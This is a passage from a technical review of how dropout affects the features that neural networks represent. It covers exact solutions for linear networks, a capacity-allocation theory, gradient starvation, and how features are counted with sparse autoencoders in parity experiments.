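Bereska and colleagues credit Marshall and Kirchner with showing that dropout induces polysemanticity, and describe their own finding, that dropout reduces superposition, as the opposite effect. The four-unit example shows that both claims can be true, but only the superposition claim is based on an estimated number of features. Marshall and Kirchner did not count polysemantic units at different dropout rates. They predicted the rise in polysemanticity from their coding argument, and the spectra support it indirectly.

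## A solvable case: dropout in a linear network

When dropout makes a layer's features noisy, a network could remove some features or represent all of them less accurately. Mianjy and colleagues solved the problem exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer and found that the best network does both. It weakens every surviving feature by the same amount and removes any feature that was no stronger than that amount.

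A linear network has no activation function, so each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and the whole network can compute only what a single matrix could. It can still spread its features over more or fewer units, and the number of features it represents has an exact definition.

### The task and the penalty

The network has to learn the rule y = Mx, where M is a fixed matrix and the inputs are whitened, as in the noise budget. The network computes UVᵀx, where column v_i of V contains the incoming weights of unit i and column u_i of U contains its outgoing weights.

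The singular value decomposition splits M into separate features:

M = σ_1a_1b_1ᵀ + σ_2a_2b_2ᵀ + …

The b_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the a_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. To represent feature i, the network has to measure the input along b_i, multiply the result by σ_i and output it along a_i. The σ_i are the singular values, in decreasing order, and σ_i is the strength of feature i. Leaving out feature i adds σ_i² to the loss, so σ_i² is its importance.

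Unit i contributes u_i(v_i · x) to the output, and dropout adds variance of λ‖u_i‖²(v_i · x)² to this contribution. With whitened inputs, the average of (v_i · x)² is ‖v_i‖². Added up over all units, this makes the expected loss

‖M − UVᵀ‖² + λ Σ_i ‖u_i‖²‖v_i‖²,

where the first term is the sum of the squared entries of M − UVᵀ. (In the autoencoder of the previous section, u_i and v_i are the same vector, which gives the fourth power there.)

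The first term depends only on the product UVᵀ, which is what the network computes. The second term, the penalty, also depends on how that product is divided among the units. A network can therefore reduce the penalty without changing its test-time output.

### Why all units carry equal weight

Let c_i = ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ be the weight that unit i carries, and let C be the sum of these weights over all h units. Their mean is C/h, and squared deviations from the mean cannot be negative, so

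0 ≤ Σ_i (c_i − C/h)² = Σ_i c_i² − C²/h.

The sum of the c_i² is therefore at least C²/h, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and equals C²/h only if all units carry the same weight.

There is also a lower limit on C. The product UVᵀ is the sum of the h matrices u_iv_iᵀ, and each of these has a single nonzero singular value, c_i. The sum of a matrix's singular values is known as its nuclear norm. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the nuclear norm of UVᵀ is at most C. If s_1, s_2, … are the singular values of UVᵀ, and so the strengths with which the network represents its features, then

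λ Σ_i c_i² ≥ (λ/h) C² ≥ (λ/h)(s_1 + s_2 + …)².

The network can reach this minimum. Suppose it starts with one unit per feature, where the incoming and outgoing weight vectors for feature i each have length √s_i, and the other units are idle. Rotating the hidden layer does not change UVᵀ. If h is a power of two, a rotation whose entries are all ±1/√h can spread every feature evenly over all h units. For other widths, Mianjy and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a rotation with the same effect on the total weights. A network whose units carry unequal weights can therefore always be improved, and at the optimum the penalty is λ/h times the squared nuclear norm.

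Under the theorem, every unit has the same total weight, but this doesn't require spreading every feature over every unit. Equally strong features can still have separate units. If the strengths differ, the best division gives each feature a number of units proportional to its strength. That number is rarely whole, so some units have to carry several features.

### Which features survive

Mianjy and colleagues show that the best network keeps the directions a_i and b_i and changes only the strengths. It remains to choose the s_i that minimize

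Σ_i (σ_i − s_i)² + (λ/h)(s_1 + s_2 + …)².

Suppose the network represents feature i slightly more strongly, raising s_i by a small amount ε. The error falls by about 2(σ_i − s_i)ε and the penalty rises by about 2(λ/h)Tε, where T is the total of all the strengths s_i. This penalty increase is the same for every feature, so at the optimum, each feature the network represents falls short of its full strength σ_i by the same amount, t = λT/h. The network does not represent features with σ_i below t.

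If ρ features survive, T is σ_1 + … + σ_ρ minus ρt. Solving for t gives

t = λ(σ_1 + … + σ_ρ) / (h + λρ).

The number of surviving features, ρ, is the largest j up to h for which σ_j is greater than λ(σ_1 + … + σ_j)/(h + λj). Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020), in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, point out that if ρ equals h, only the h strongest features survive, even if others are also stronger than t, because the layer has no units left for them.

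The formula implies that the strongest feature always survives, however high the dropout rate. It also implies that if features are equally strong and the layer has enough units for them, dropout weakens them but removes none. For example, eight features of strength 1 in a layer of 16 units would all survive at p = 0.9, each with a strength of 0.18. In this model, features disappear because they are weaker than others, whereas in the toy model of Guo and colleagues, a narrow layer represented some features and left out others of equal importance.

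### Eight features in sixteen units

Suppose M has eight features. The strongest has strength 1, and each of the others is 0.7 times as strong as the one before it. The hidden layer has 16 units, twice as many as it needs without dropout. The table gives the strength of each feature in the best network at four dropout rates.

| Strength without dropout | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
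| 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.866 | 0.683 | 0.542 |
| 0.700 | 0.656 | 0.566 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| 0.490 | 0.446 | 0.356 | 0.173 | 0.032 |
| 0.343 | 0.299 | 0.209 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 0.240 | 0.196 | 0.106 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.118 | 0.074 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.082 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss per survivor, t | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.317 | 0.458 |
| Survivors | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The network represents all eight features until the dropout rate p reaches about 0.35, when it loses the weakest. The second-strongest disappears only above p = 0.97. Features weaken gradually before they disappear. At p = 0.5, the sixth-strongest has lost 80% of its strength, while the strongest has lost 13%. If the 16 units are divided among the features in proportion to their strengths, the strongest gets about six and a half units and the sixth-strongest about a quarter of one.

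A network with no redundancy would give each feature one unit and leave the other eight idle. Its penalty would be λ(s_1² + s_2² + …), so the features would not affect one another, and the best strength for each would be σ_i/(1 + λ). At p = 0.5 this network would halve all eight features and drop none. Its expected loss would be 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the network that spreads its features and drops two.

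The two networks differ because a weak feature adds more noise when units are shared. A feature of strength s on its own unit adds noise of only λs², which is negligible if s is small. In a layer with shared units, it also adds noise to all the other features, in proportion to s. If the feature is weak enough, this noise outweighs the benefit of representing it. This proves, for one simple kind of network, that spreading features over shared units can cause the network to drop the weakest. The layer has eight spare units, so the cause is noise and not a lack of dimensions.

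### Does training find the optimum?

Mianjy and colleagues tested the theory on linear networks with 80 inputs and 120 outputs, using a random target matrix whose singular values decayed exponentially. The hidden layer had 20 or 80 units, and λ was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 (dropout rates of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5). The average loss over 50 runs converged to the theorem's optimal value, and the weights c_i became equal, faster at higher dropout rates. They did not track the number of surviving features, but a network has to represent the features at close to the predicted strengths to get close to the optimal loss.

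There is less proof that training always gets there. For autoencoders that use the same weights for input and output, Mianjy and colleagues proved that the units carry equal weight at every local optimum, at any dropout rate. They also proved that every local optimum is a global one if

λ < hσ_h / (σ_1 + … + σ_h − hσ_h).

Rearranging the formula for ρ shows that this is exactly the condition for h features to survive. So the guarantee does not apply when dropout removes features that the layer has room for, as in the eight-feature example. Mianjy and colleagues note that the condition may not be necessary.

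Training may also take longer to reach the optimum in wide networks. Senen-Cerda and Sanders estimated how fast a network with a single output converges once it is near an optimum, treating training as a continuous process that follows the average gradient. In wide layers, the estimated rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/h. With 16 units, it is highest at a dropout rate of 0.8.

### Fixed and adaptive dropout rates

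The dropout factor and the width enter the formula for t only through the ratio λ/h, so at a fixed dropout rate a wide enough layer loses nothing. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) had already noticed a version of this in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, where they studied the equivalent problem of approximating a given matrix by a product of two others, with dropout on the columns. Replacing each unit with two copies and dividing all their weights by √2 leaves the product unchanged and halves the penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed dropout rate therefore favours ever wider layers and doesn't limit the number of features.

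Cavazza and colleagues proposed raising the dropout rate p with the width so that λ/h stays constant. A rate of 0.1 for a single unit then becomes 0.64 for 16 units and 0.95 for 160. They tested a fixed rate and this adaptive rate on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10 with added noise. Dropout at a fixed rate of 0.1 hardly changed the rank of the solution, which remained high because of the noise. The adaptive rate recovered the ten underlying features.

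Mianjy and colleagues claim that ordinary dropout, at a fixed rate, favours low-rank solutions. Their claim and the result above are both right, despite the apparent conflict, because the outcome depends on how t compares with the singular values. At p = 0.1, λ is 1/9, and with 160 units λ/h is 0.0007, so t is very small. Mianjy and colleagues objected that nobody uses an adaptive rate of this kind in practice. That is a fair point, but it also means the theorem predicts little loss of features in wide layers with mild dropout.

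### Several hidden layers

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the analysis to linear networks with k hidden layers of widths h_1, …, h_k and dropout in each. The penalty is then at least ν times the squared nuclear norm of the whole network's matrix, where

ν = (1 + λ/h_1)(1 + λ/h_2) … (1 + λ/h_k) − 1.

With one hidden layer, ν is λ/h as before. At p = 0.5 and 16 units per layer, ν rises from 0.06 with one layer to 0.13 with two and 0.27 with four. ν increases with dropout rate and depth, and decreases with width.

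The result is weaker than for a single hidden layer, because it is not known whether a deep network can always reach this lower bound. Mianjy and Arora proved that it does when the network represents only one feature, so they found the exact optimum only when dropout removes all features but the strongest. This happens if σ_1 − σ_2 is at least σ_2/ν. The eight-feature example satisfies this condition at p = 0.9 with three hidden layers of 16 units. One feature survives, with a strength of 0.26, whereas three survive with a single hidden layer.

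In their experiments, higher dropout rates produced deep linear networks of lower rank. But the surviving features did not all shrink by the same amount, so the formula for t is not exact for these deep networks. In networks with one output and five hidden layers of five units, training quickly brought the penalty close to its lower bound.

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar effect in a nonlinear network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At higher dropout rates, the activations in both its first and last layers had a lower numerical rank. This fits the steeper eigenvalue spectra that Marshall and Kirchner found, but the same objection applies, because rank does not count features in superposition.

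### What the linear case leaves out

A linear network never represents more features than it has units, so it has no superposition for dropout to reduce. Sparsity also makes no difference, because the expected loss depends on the inputs only through their variances and correlations, and a feature active in every input can have the same variance as one that is rarely active but large. With a ReLU, sparse features can share dimensions and are easier to separate from dropout noise.

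In the nonlinear networks that Mori and Mignacco analysed, strong dropout can also prevent the units from distinguishing even equally important features, whereas the linear theorem predicts that all of them survive.

The theorem also describes the minimum of the expected loss, which is averaged over all masks, while training uses one random mask at a time. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) examines this difference for linear regression, a network without hidden layers, with dropout on the inputs. At a fixed learning rate, the weights do not settle at the minimum because the random masks keep moving them, but their average over many training steps converges to it. The difference is probably minor for small learning rates.

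A more serious problem is that the penalty can vanish in very wide networks. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies networks with one nonlinear hidden layer as the width goes to infinity. If many units are active at every step, the effects of the masks on the output average out, which removes the penalty. Preserving it requires raising the dropout rate with the width so that only a limited number of units stay active, much as Cavazza and colleagues proposed. The learning rate must then also shrink at least as fast as 1/h, which Chizat and colleagues consider impractical. At higher learning rates, dropout in the limit only makes each unit skip some of its updates, with no penalty to weaken or remove features. Chizat and colleagues suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss instead. Their proofs assume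 bounded, smooth units and infinite width, so they don't rule out a substantial penalty in a layer of 16 units.

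## How features compete for the capacity that remains

In a linear network, dropout removes weak features because they add noise, even when the layer has room for them. Bereska and colleagues proposed instead that features compete for limited capacity and that the network responds by "pruning less essential features". They relied here on a theory of how a layer's limited dimensions should be divided among features, from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022).

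### A share of a dimension

Suppose a layer has D dimensions and represents feature i by the vector w_i. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

which is the dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues in another form. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is also the share of the variance in a reading along w_i that comes from feature i itself. A capacity of 0.5 means that the other features cause half of the variance.

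Scherlis and colleagues proved that the features' shares of capacity never add up to more than D. They also proved that for any list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to D, some arrangement of vectors produces those shares. A network can therefore divide its capacity in whatever way lowers its loss the most.

### The price of capacity

The marginal value of capacity for a feature is the amount by which the loss falls, per unit of capacity, when the feature gets slightly more. If two features each have part of a dimension and their marginal values differ, moving some capacity to the one with the higher value lowers the loss. At the optimum, all partly represented features must therefore have the same marginal value. This common value is the price μ, and there are three possible outcomes for a feature:

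- It gets nothing if even the first sliver of capacity is worth no more than μ.
- It gets part of a dimension, up to the point where its marginal value equals μ.
- It gets a whole dimension if the last sliver is still worth at least μ.

When total capacity is smaller, each unit must reduce the loss by more to be worth allocating to a feature, so some features are dropped and others share dimensions. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can realise every division of the total capacity, so it does not depend on the exact formula for C_i.

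Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each increment of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. If each increment helps more instead, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than giving two features half each, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

### A model with an exact solution

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model whose units square their inputs. The network has to learn

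y = Σ_i v_i x_i²,

where the x_i are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of the D units takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the sum of the units plus a bias. Writing n_i for the squared length of w_i, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The first term is the error in the features' strengths. It is zero if n_i equals v_i for every feature, and leaving out feature i adds (k − 1)v_i² to this term. The second term is the interference between features whose directions overlap.

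The number k is the kurtosis of the features, E[x⁴]/E[x²]², which is high when much of the variance comes from rare, large values. It is 1 for a variable that is always +1 or −1, 1.8 for one spread uniformly around zero and 3 for a normal distribution. If a feature is active with probability q and zero otherwise, its kurtosis is that of its active values divided by q, so sparsity raises it. If the active values are spread uniformly around zero, the kurtosis exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than 60% of the time, and is about 11 when it is active 16% of the time. The higher the kurtosis, the more the network gains from representing a feature relative to the interference it causes.

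In this model the marginal value of capacity for feature i is 2(n_i/C_i)². For k above 3 the returns diminish, and the best allocation is

C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)θ) − 2/(k − 3),

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The cut-off θ is whatever number makes the capacities add up to D. A feature gets a whole dimension if v_i is at least θ and nothing if v_i is at most 2θ/(k − 1). The price is μ = 2θ². (Scherlis and colleagues use the same letter for the price in their general argument and for θ here, which is easy to miss.)

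If k is 3 or less, returns do not diminish, and the network gives one dimension to each of the D most important features and ignores the others.

### Six features and three budgets

Suppose six features have k = 11 and importances 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343, 0.24 and 0.168. The table shows how much capacity each feature receives when the layer has three, two or one dimensions.

| Importance v_i | D = 3 | D = 2 | D = 1 |
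|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.700 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.490 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.343 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.240 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.168 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Price μ | 1.11 | 2.28 | 5.01 |
| Features kept | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The marginal value of giving a feature more capacity falls from 50v_i² when it has none to 2v_i² when it has a whole dimension. A feature gains capacity only while this value exceeds a cutoff, which is higher at D = 2 than at D = 3. For the most important feature, the value at a whole dimension is 2, which is above the cutoff at D = 3 but below it at D = 2, so even this feature has to share a dimension in the smaller layer. For the least important feature, the value at no capacity is 1.41, so it gets a small share at D = 3 and none at D = 2.

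When two thirds of the capacity is removed, the network loses only two of its six features, because the remaining features overlap more. With k at or below 3, the same cuts would leave exactly three, two and one features. The number of features lost therefore depends on their sparsity as well as on the size of the cut. At D = 3, sharing capacity gives a loss of 1.29 despite the interference, compared with 2.03 for a network that represents only the three most important features.

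Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained the model with other activation functions, including ReLU. They also found that many features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model stay close to a capacity of one half, probably because they form pairs that point in opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, features sometimes shared dimensions even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The order in which features lose capacity is therefore more likely to carry over to other networks than the exact amount each feature gets.

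### Is dropout like having fewer dimensions?

Scherlis and colleagues do not model dropout. Applying their theory to it means assuming that dropout acts like a reduction in D, and the definition of capacity does not directly support this assumption. C_i stays the same when all the features rotate together, so it does not depend on how many units a feature is spread over. A feature with a direction to itself has a capacity of 1 whether it uses one unit or sixteen. By this definition, the two features spread over four units in the earlier example take up two of the four dimensions, and their redundancy leaves the other two unused instead of consuming them.

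Adding dropout to the quadratic model shows why a network might leave dimensions empty. If dropout acts on the squared outputs, it adds λ times the sum of their mean squares to the loss. When the features are at right angles and the network spreads each one evenly over all D units, this penalty is

(λ/D) [3(Σ_i n_i)² + (k − 3) Σ_i n_i²].

For k above 3, no other arrangement with the same strengths n_i has a lower penalty. The first part has the same form as the penalty in the linear network, where λ/h multiplies the square of the total strength. Strengthening any feature therefore increases the penalty on all the others.

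A layer of eight units has two more dimensions than it needs for the same six features. When the total loss is minimised with dropout, the layer represents six features at p = 0.5, five at p = 0.8 and four at p = 0.9. These happen to be the same features that layers with three, two and one dimensions, respectively, represent without dropout. With dropout, however, each represented feature has its own dimension, so there is no superposition. At p = 0.9 the capacities add up to only four, although the limit is eight. Because the limit does not bind, its multiplier μ is zero, and a wider layer would help only by reducing the noise.

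The analogy with a smaller D does match the linear solution in that the least important features disappear first, and features weaken before they disappear. The formulas are also similar. In the linear network, a surviving feature has strength σ_i − t. In the quadratic model without dropout and with k = 11, a feature with part of a dimension has strength 1.25(v_i − θ/5). Each formula subtracts a common amount that increases as conditions get worse, and features below that amount vanish.

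Reducing D makes the surviving features overlap more, whereas dropout leaves them at right angles in the linear network and in the quadratic model with spare dimensions. Counting features cannot distinguish these effects, but measuring the angles between their directions could. If a layer has more features than units, both effects can occur together. The exact calculation is then harder, because only a limited number of directions spread a feature evenly over all the units. With two units there are only two such directions, ignoring sign, so five features cannot each have a different one.

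Shi and colleagues object more generally that a feature's capacity, C_i, describes only the geometry of the feature directions, so it doesn't show how accurately a later layer can recover the feature or whether the network uses it.

### When a layer really is narrower

The theory applies more directly when someone actually reduces a layer's width. One such case is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that narrow students stop improving because they have no room for all of the teacher's features. If each feature is inactive with probability α, they estimate that a student can keep

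g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

features per dimension. They assume that the student keeps the most important features, so the total importance of the remaining ones sets a minimum for its loss.

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, this minimum correlated with the loss of trained students at 0.93. They also used sparse autoencoders to estimate that one layer of the language model Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 units wide, represents about 28,700 features, each active less than 1% of the time. At that sparsity g(α) is about 27, so a student 128 units wide would keep 3,446 features and lose more than 25,000.

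Sarkar and Deka trained students of five widths. As predicted, the students' final losses fell as width increased, from 1.32 at 128 units to 0.59 at 1,024. The widest student was as wide as the teacher, so lack of width explains only the additional 0.73 in the narrowest student's loss. A classifier could still identify six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or about sports, from the narrowest student's activations about as accurately as from the teacher's. Sarkar and Deka concluded that the student had instead lost thousands of minor features.

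The results fit the idea that the network loses features in order of importance, but they do not test it independently, because the formula assumes that order and nobody checked which features the network had lost. The formula also treats each feature as either kept or lost, whereas the quadratic model would predict a lot of partial representation with features this sparse.

Differences in importance also can't explain every missing feature. In the quadratic model with k above 3, equally important features all get the same capacity, D divided by their number, and none disappears. But in the toy model that Guo and colleagues trained, narrow layers left out some of a set of equally important features. They explain this by comparing the error from leaving a feature out, which is the same at any width, with the error from representing it, which comes from interference. Interference grows with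 the number of features active at once and shrinks as the layer gets wider. In a narrow layer, leaving some features out reduces the total error because the others interfere less. If all the features are equally useful, importance doesn't determine which ones are left out.

When features differed in frequency, the more frequent ones also each took up a larger share of a dimension and had less interference. This resembles the allocation in the quadratic model, except that it depends on frequency rather than importance.

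*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the toy model, when a layer uses its whole capacity, its features fall into blocks at right angles to one another. Features interfere only within their block, and each block spreads its vectors evenly over the dimensions it occupies. Scherlis and colleagues had already described this block structure. Features therefore compete most directly with others in their block, and a feature in another block can change without interfering with them. But both results assume that the capacities add up to D. This assumption fails in the eight-unit example at p = 0.9, where dropout makes the best network leave half its dimensions empty.

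### Features that are learned first

All of these theories describe the network with the lowest loss. Training may not find that network, as Shi and colleagues point out about the allocation result in particular. Another explanation for missing features is that the network learns some features first, after which learning the rest would reduce the loss only slightly.

The best-known form of competition between features is *gradient starvation*, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. A network trained with cross-entropy learns mostly from examples it still gets wrong or is unsure about. Once it can classify an example confidently from a common feature, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient and so does little to teach the network a second feature.

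*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker in a simplified, nearly linear network.

The paper's simplest experiment makes a lack of capacity an unlikely explanation. A ReLU network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a small shift let a straight line separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate, even though 500 units are more than enough to represent two features. Longer training, weight decay, batch normalization and dropout did not make it use the vertical coordinate.

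A second experiment used handwritten digits coloured so that colour usually predicted the correct label in training but the wrong one in testing. An ordinary network relied on colour and got 23.7% of the test images right. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised accuracy to 68.4% because the network also used the shapes of the digits. The paper proposed this penalty as a remedy for gradient starvation.

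Recent work gives other reasons to think that learning order matters. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a very simple linear network whose weights start near zero. The network activates one feature at a time. After each activation, it adjusts the features it already has, which changes the remaining error. The correlation of each inactive feature with that error determines how fast it approaches activation. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between complex rules and simpler shortcuts as established, and studies how the training algorithm affects the outcome.

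*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and Sikimić, 2026) reports a lasting core of about 50 features in the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The core was largely fixed within the first 1% of training, when features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster than later. Stecher and colleagues used the way features fired at the very beginning to predict which would join the core, and were right in four cases out of five. This shows that early features persist, but that may be because they are the most useful ones.

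A feature may survive dropout because it is important enough to receive some of the limited capacity, or because the network learned it early. These explanations usually predict the same survivors, since frequent and strong features tend to be both important and learned early, so most of the evidence is ambiguous. The predictions differ when a feature is important but hard to learn. If survival depends on how capacity is shared, two equally important features should receive equal shares however difficult they are, the order of training should not affect the final result, and widening the layer should restore lost features. If survival depends on learning order instead, the easier feature should survive, training the harder one first should protect it, and extra width should make little difference.

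The two explanations also apply to different tasks. Gradient starvation occurs only when features can replace each other in predicting the same label. If each feature has its own output, learning one does not remove the errors from which the network would learn the other, but the two can still compete for dimensions.

Dropout could even have opposite effects under the two explanations. It disturbs the features a network has already learned, which makes some confident predictions uncertain again and restores part of the gradient for other features. In a layer of 500 units, the disturbance is probably too small to matter because the network can spread a feature across many units. In a narrow layer it could be larger, so dropout might help a feature starved of gradient, whereas the capacity explanation predicts that narrow layers lose more features under dropout.

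*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) came closest to separating the effect of a feature's difficulty from that of its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks with 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each on a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks eventually computed both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

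Training the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining difference arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to the four inputs. Both training order and a feature's difficulty therefore affect how strongly a network represents it. Layer width had little effect, which is evidence against scarce capacity as the cause, though the networks did not lose any features in these experiments.

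They also varied the dropout rate. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature remained dominant. With Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, the easy feature dominated earlier in training, but moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard one by the end. Dropout can change how strongly a network represents its features without removing any of them. Such a change could look like a gain or loss of features under a measure that weights each feature by its activation.

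## Counting features in networks trained with dropout

The main evidence that dropout reduces the number of features in trained networks comes from Bereska and colleagues, who reported a lower feature count using a measure that weights each feature by its activation. They proposed redundancy as the cause, but several other causes could explain the drop.

### From activations to a number

The measure relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). From a layer's activations, a, the SAE computes a strength for every dictionary entry, z = ReLU(Wa + b), and then rebuilds the activations as a′ = Wᵀz. Training minimises

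‖a − a′‖² + β Σ_i |z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Ideally, each entry represents one feature.

Bereska and colleagues average the strength of each entry over many inputs and divide it by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share of the activation, r_i. The number of effective features is

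F = exp(−Σ_i r_i ln r_i).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and its exponential is F, the number of features. F equals n when n entries have equal shares and is lower when their shares are unequal. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. Dividing F by the width h gives ψ, and a layer counts as in superposition if ψ is above 1.

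With four features whose shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, F is 3.6. If the shares change to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to 2.6, although all four features are still there.

Counting active entries would give four in both cases. Bereska and colleagues preferred entropy because it gives less weight to rare and weak features. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, for example, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at least some of the time, but F was 5,600.

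Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, but their F is only 2.6. So describing F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, as they do, isn't literally true. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the width. A weak feature that the decoder recovers accurately counts fully towards the packing degree but adds little to ψ.

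If dropout weakens all features by the same percentage, the shares and F stay the same. In the linear network, however, it subtracts the same amount from every feature, so the weak ones lose a larger share. The next table applies the entropy formula to the earlier example of eight features in sixteen units, assuming an SAE that recovers every feature perfectly. (A feature's strength in the hidden layer is the square root of its overall strength, because the incoming and outgoing weights contribute equally.)

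| Dropout rate | Features represented | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.6 |

Here F is a good estimate of the number of features. It starts to fall before the first feature disappears, but it stays close to the true number once features begin to disappear. On a real network, its accuracy depends mostly on the SAE.

### How well the measure works

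Bereska and colleagues tested F on 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, where they could check the answer. They trained each model to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five units, and varied the sparsity of the features across models. They calculated a reference value for superposition directly from each model's weights. Then they trained SAEs with 40 entries on 10,000 activation samples per model, as one would for a network whose features are unknown. The SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

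A simpler measure, based on the total size of the weights, had the same correlation as entropy, 0.99, on the toy models' own weights. But it failed on the SAEs' weights, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 when the reference values ranged from 1 to 4. The entropy measure also worked in most of the settings tested. It did worse when β was very high and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or so large that single features split into several entries.

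Splitting is a serious problem for any method that counts dictionary entries, because a larger dictionary might always yield more features. Bereska and colleagues checked for this in networks with 64 hidden units trained on parity tasks, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 entries. When the penalty weight β was 0.1 or 1, the feature count F stopped growing as the dictionary grew. When β was 0.01, F kept growing, and when β was 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

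In the first of two further experiments on algorithmic tasks, Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some of them compiled directly from readable programs. F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the number of dimensions dropped below these values, F fell with it and performance collapsed. They took this as indirect evidence that F reflects real limits on capacity.

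In the second experiment, a network learned addition modulo 53. It first memorised the training examples. Much later it learned to generalise, and F dropped sharply at that point. A network can therefore improve while F falls, when one compact method replaces many memorised cases.

None of this shows how F responds to dropout. The toy models differed in sparsity, and a high correlation over a wide range of sparsity does not rule out a bias that depends on how a network was trained. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count. They warn that SAEs can contain entries that the network doesn't use, which raises F, or reconstruct the activations poorly, which may lower it. The formula also treats features as independent directions, but real features can be correlated or curved.

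Cui, Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They show that unless the true features are extremely sparse, standard SAEs generally fail to recover them, because some shrink and others vanish. The features in the parity experiment are probably not that sparse, since each task is active on about a third of the inputs and each bit is on half the time.

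### The parity experiment

The dropout experiment uses a simplified version of a task from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each input has 15 bits. The first three select one of three tasks, and the other twelve contain four bits for each task. The network has to report the parity of the selected task's four bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the second task is selected and its bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is "odd", whatever the other tasks' eight bits are.

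Bereska and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units and one output. (The appendix also lists a width of 256.) They used dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and trained every network for 300 passes through the data. Five random seeds per setting gave 200 networks across the four main widths. They fitted three SAEs to each network, with β = 0.1 and four times as many entries as hidden units. They applied dropout before the ReLU, but applying it afterwards would give the next layer the same numbers because a ReLU turns zero into zero and preserves positive scaling.

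F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose. It fell sharply in the narrow networks and less in the wide ones. Accuracy also fell steadily, which Bereska and colleagues mention only in the caption of the figure plotting these results. They plot the values for individual widths and dropout rates as curves but don't list the numbers.

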